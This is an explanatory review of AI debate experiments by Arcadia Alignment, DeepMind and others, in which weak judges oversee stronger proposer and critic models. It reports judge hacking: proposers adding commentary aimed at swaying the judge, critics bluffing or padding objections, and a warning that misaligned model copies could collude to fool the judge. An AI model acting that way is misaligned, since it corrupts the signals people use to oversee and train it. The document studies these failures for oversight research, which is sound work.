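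With no critic, the proposer picks B, which is wrong. If the critic chooses its critiques at random, each solution gets its average score and A wins. If the critic always chooses its strongest critique, A wins by more, so optimising the critic does not change the outcome here. Optimising would change it if critiques 1 and 2 had left B at 0.95. B's average would then be 0.68, which beats A's, and A would win only if the critic always chose its strongest critique.

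To vary the pressure on the proposer, Arcadia Alignment calculated what would happen if it drew n solutions at random from a pool of N, with repeats allowed, and kept the one with the highest score. The chance of keeping the solution that ranks r-th from the bottom is

(r ÷ N)ⁿ − ((r − 1) ÷ N)ⁿ

In the example, N is 3, and a single draw has a 33% chance of giving the right solution, A. With ten draws and no critic, A ranks second, and its chance of being selected falls to (2/3)¹⁰ − (1/3)¹⁰, or about 2%. The extra draws raise the judge's score but lower accuracy, which is a small example of judge hacking. With a critic, A ranks first and its chance rises to 98%.

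In the real experiment, the pools held 50 solutions per problem, 50 critiques per solution and 20 rebuttals per critique, which took about 52,500 calls to the debating model for each problem. In the main runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both roles and Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open model, judged with one-word verdicts. The 28 problems included programming tasks, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

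When the judge scored solutions without a critic, stronger selection lowered the proposer's accuracy on programming tasks but raised it by about 20 percentage points on grid puzzles. Adding a critic generally improved solutions, and it reduced judge hacking on both programming and proofs. A rebuttal from the proposer helped further on programming and grid puzzles but lowered accuracy on proofs. Arcadia Alignment also compared debate with giving the proposer more room to think, matched to the extra text in a debate. Debate did better on programming and grid puzzles, while extra thinking did better on proofs.

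Optimising the critic made no clear difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks. However, even the unoptimised critic was told to attack the solution and never concede, so the experiment did not compare an adversarial critic with a neutral one. According to a follow-up comment on the post, averaging the judge's scores over many critiques helped a lot because it reduced noise, but picking the most damaging critique added little, except on programming tasks with a rebuttal.

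### A counterexample with the wrong number in it

Optimising the critic did help on five of the ten programming tasks, mostly because a stronger critic could find an input on which the program fails. In one of these tasks, a walker starts at the centre of a star-shaped network with N arms of M points each and moves to a random neighbouring point at every step. The program must give the average number of steps the walker needs to visit every point. The proposer's program used the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1), which gives the correct value of 20 for the sample in the problem statement (N = 2, M = 2) but is wrong in general.

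For two arms with one point each, the program calculates 2 × 1 × (2 + 2 − 1) = 6. A weak critique included this case but also miscalculated the answer as 6, so it identified no error there. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique calculated 4 for the same case, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

Arcadia Alignment presents the stronger critique as a successful counterexample, but the critique gives the wrong value. The correct value is 5. The walker takes one step to an end and one step back. If x is the average number of steps after that, then x = ½ × 1 + ½ × (2 + x), because half the time the walker returns to the end it has already visited and wastes two steps. This gives x = 3, for a total of 5. The judge's verdict was right, because the program does fail on this input, but the judge either did not check the critic's arithmetic or made the same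 mistake. A critique can therefore improve the reward even if the judge has not followed the reasoning correctly.

With only 28 problems, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit from optimising the critic. Arcadia Alignment had also picked problems that Sonnet solved no more than 60% of the time, though 30 randomly chosen problems showed similar trends. Unlike best-of-N, which can only select from what a model already writes, training can teach a model habits it almost never showed before, and a trick it learns on one problem can spread to the rest.

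### Better solutions from worse verdicts

Kenton and colleagues discuss an experiment in which another team used reinforcement learning to train debaters on competition problems from the MATH benchmark. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the weaker of the two judges was Llama 3.1 8B. With this judge, training with a critic made the proposer more accurate than training it to defend its solution alone, but less accurate than rewarding it based on the true answers. With the other judge, which was as capable as the debaters, the protocols led to about the same accuracy, probably because that judge could already grade the solutions almost perfectly.

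Meanwhile, the weak judge's verdicts got worse. The critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. The proposer could still improve because this kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem. For example, a judge might approve 90% of correct solutions and 50% of wrong ones early in training, then 30% and 10% later. The judge would then reject most correct solutions, but they would still receive a higher average reward than wrong ones, so training would still favor correct solutions.

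The plotted results show that answers can improve while verdicts get worse, but they are weak evidence about how much debate helps, because they came from a single random seed and the team had put more effort into the instructions for debate than into those for the baseline. Kenton and colleagues add that the debaters could already solve most of the problems, and think this is why the team handicapped the debaters by limiting how long they could reason.

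### Google DeepMind's training runs

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported training a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on harder problems, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. One model played both proposer and critic, with different instructions for each role. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that was kept fixed during training. Working alone, the judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems, which the researchers had kept out of training. The proposer started slightly below that accuracy and soon passed it.

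In the basic debate, the proposer writes a solution and the critic writes an objection. Both can reason privately before they write. The judge reads the problem and both texts, then votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. The proposer's reward, r, is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r. The critic also loses reward if it exceeds a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. In the baseline, there is no critic, and the same judge votes after reading the problem and the solution.

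| What decides the proposer's reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The figure of 45% for the "performance gap recovered" comes from these peaks, before rounding:

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 = 45%

The gain is therefore about 2 percentage points. Training on the judge's votes without a critic had already raised the proposer's accuracy by roughly 6 points.

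The 45% is also uncertain because the ceiling comes from one training run, compared with three for the baseline and four for debate. If the ceiling were 75.85%, the lower end of the researchers' interval, the share would be 66%. They estimate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is higher than the baseline's, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

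Kenton and colleagues put more weight on what happened after the peak. Accuracy stayed close to its peak with a critic but declined without one, even as reward kept rising. A developer who lacks true answers cannot tell when accuracy has passed its peak, so this stability may matter much more than the 2 points.

### Measuring whether the judge holds up

To follow the quality of the verdicts, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for verdicts that have nothing to do with the truth. If TP is the number of right solutions the judge approves, TN the wrong ones it rejects, FP the wrong ones it approves and FN the right ones it rejects, then

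MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

If a judge reviews 100 solutions, 70 of them right, and approves 63 of the right ones and 9 of the wrong ones, its MCC is 0.61. If the proposer then learns to sway the judge, the judge might approve 69 of the right ones and 27 of the wrong ones. Approvals would rise from 72 to 96, even though the number of right solutions is still 70. The share of correct verdicts would fall only from 84% to 72%, but MCC would drop to 0.20.

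In the baseline runs, MCC fell steadily. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained commentary aimed at influencing the judge. With debate, MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the proposer's solutions late in training did not contain such commentary, although they still took some shortcuts.

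Judge hacking also seems to carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. Kenton and colleagues inferred this from runs that used a fifth of the training problems. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses stay much the same across problems, while the mathematics differs.

In another test, the researchers instructed the proposer to give wrong answers. It did so at first, but training raised its accuracy to about the usual peak, with or without a critic. Solving the problem was apparently an easier way to earn reward than deceiving the judge. The researchers call this a mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive might not stop as readily as one that was following an instruction. In their blog post about the work, Kenton and colleagues also warn that debate gives an accurate signal only if both players are trying to win, because two misaligned copies of a model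 could cooperate to fool the judge.

### A weaker judge and an extra round

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems unaided. Judge hacking set in faster. MCC held up better with a critic than without one, and best when the proposer could also rebut the critic. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, accuracy nearly matched that of debate with the ordinary judge and no rebuttal.

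Rebuttals had barely changed single verdicts on code and logic, but *When does debate help a weak judge?* left open whether they might help in training. In the DeepMind runs, they helped only the weakened judge. In early trials with the ordinary judge, one critique already kept the verdicts stable, and an extra round made no difference.

Weakening the judge made an extra round more valuable, which counts somewhat against the idea that debate can't help very weak judges. However, the weakened judge was still a fairly capable model with little room to think, so the result may not apply to a model that cannot follow the argument at all.

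It is also unclear whether judge hacking depends on how far the judge lags behind the proposer or only on how good the judge is. Turning off the judge's reasoning changed both. Wang found some evidence against the first explanation. In one comparison, a judge about six times the size of the model in training was hacked 3.5 times sooner than a more accurate judge about five times the size of its model. More accurate judges also tended to approve fewer wrong answers late in training. But 12 pairings were too few to separate the two explanations, and only one judge was smaller than the model it supervised.

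### The critic can hack the judge too

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the judge favored longer objections. The critic wrote longer and longer ones and soon won on almost every problem, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably end this way unless developers restrict the players. The critic has an inherent advantage because it can tailor its objection to a solution it has already read, while the proposer has to anticipate every possible objection.

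Even with a limit, the critic mixed real objections with quibbles and exaggeration, and it often bluffed when facing the weakened judge. In some runs the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely did, because its reward depended only on votes against the proposer.

In the blog post, the researchers argue that they can tolerate a dishonest critic because, after training, a developer would keep only the proposer's first answer. They compare the critic to a highly motivated lawyer, who must make the strongest case whatever the facts. They worry that the word limit may also stop the critic from explaining a subtle error. A critic may need more than 150 words to expose a gap in a long derivation.

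A further experiment suggests that part of the critic's difficulty is convincing the judge. Kenton and colleagues used true answers to train critics on solutions from a fixed proposer. The critic learned to mark solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge's votes may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may be too hard to persuade.

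Training the critic alongside the proposer still seems to have been necessary. In preliminary runs, fixed critics, which did not learn during training, gave results similar to or worse than the baseline without a critic. *RLAC* (Wu et al., 2026) likewise found that trained critics worked better than fixed ones for factual writing and code. Arcadia Alignment's null result seems to conflict with these findings, but best-of-N may not push the proposer far enough to find a fixed critic's weaknesses. Arcadia Alignment itself suggests that optimising the critic may matter only once the proposer has begun to exploit the unoptimised version.

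Other attempts at debate training have failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a 1-billion-parameter model on QuALITY. One copy broke a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimated the probability that each was true. The copies settled into uninformative strategies or exploited errors in the estimates. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what training can teach. Their result is only weak evidence about the DeepMind design because the models were so small and the protocol was different.

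### How a critic could help when nothing is hidden

Debate's advantage over the baseline in the DeepMind runs must have come from the content of the critic's objections or from how the judge reacted to them. The judge could read the whole problem and the whole solution, so text withheld from the judge can't explain the advantage. Trust in a better-informed critic is not a convincing explanation either, because the critic objected to nearly everything by the end of training, and a judge who copied it would have rejected nearly everything. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critic could agree with a solution, and a judge could do well by copying its verdict.

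An objection that names a missing step shows the judge where to look, as the factors of 8,051 show a judge what to multiply. An objection might also help just by making the judge more careful. With a critic, the judge kept working through the solutions step by step, while in the baseline its assessments became shorter. Kenton and colleagues do not know why debate kept the verdicts stable, and they report no run that replaced the critic with a standard warning to check for errors. The poor results with fixed critics suggest such a warning would not be enough.

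These results weaken the case that debate helps only by revealing information hidden from the judge. They may also explain why earlier tests in which the judge had the same information as the debaters found so little benefit. According to Kenton and colleagues, debate's main benefit appeared during training, as the baseline's proposer learned to exploit the judge. A test of single verdicts on an untrained model's solutions would miss most of that benefit.

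The evidence comes from competition mathematics, where every problem has one correct final answer. A persuasive falsehood may be much harder to detect in a research plan or a summary of a long document. But as on the olympiad problems, marking by final answers may have made debate look less useful than it is, because a judge who learns that a step is invalid may still have to solve the whole problem.

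Developers would have little reason to use debate on problems like these, because training on the true answers works better. Debate is for tasks that have no answer key. In this experiment, the researchers used the answer key both to measure the final result and to discover that accuracy collapsed when the critic could write at length. Without it, they would have seen the critic win nearly every debate but could not have been sure whether the solutions were bad or the judge was making mistakes. Kenton and colleagues suggest using a more powerful model, kept out of training, as a substitute for true answers on such tasks. That would help only if the stronger model does not share the judge's weaknesses.
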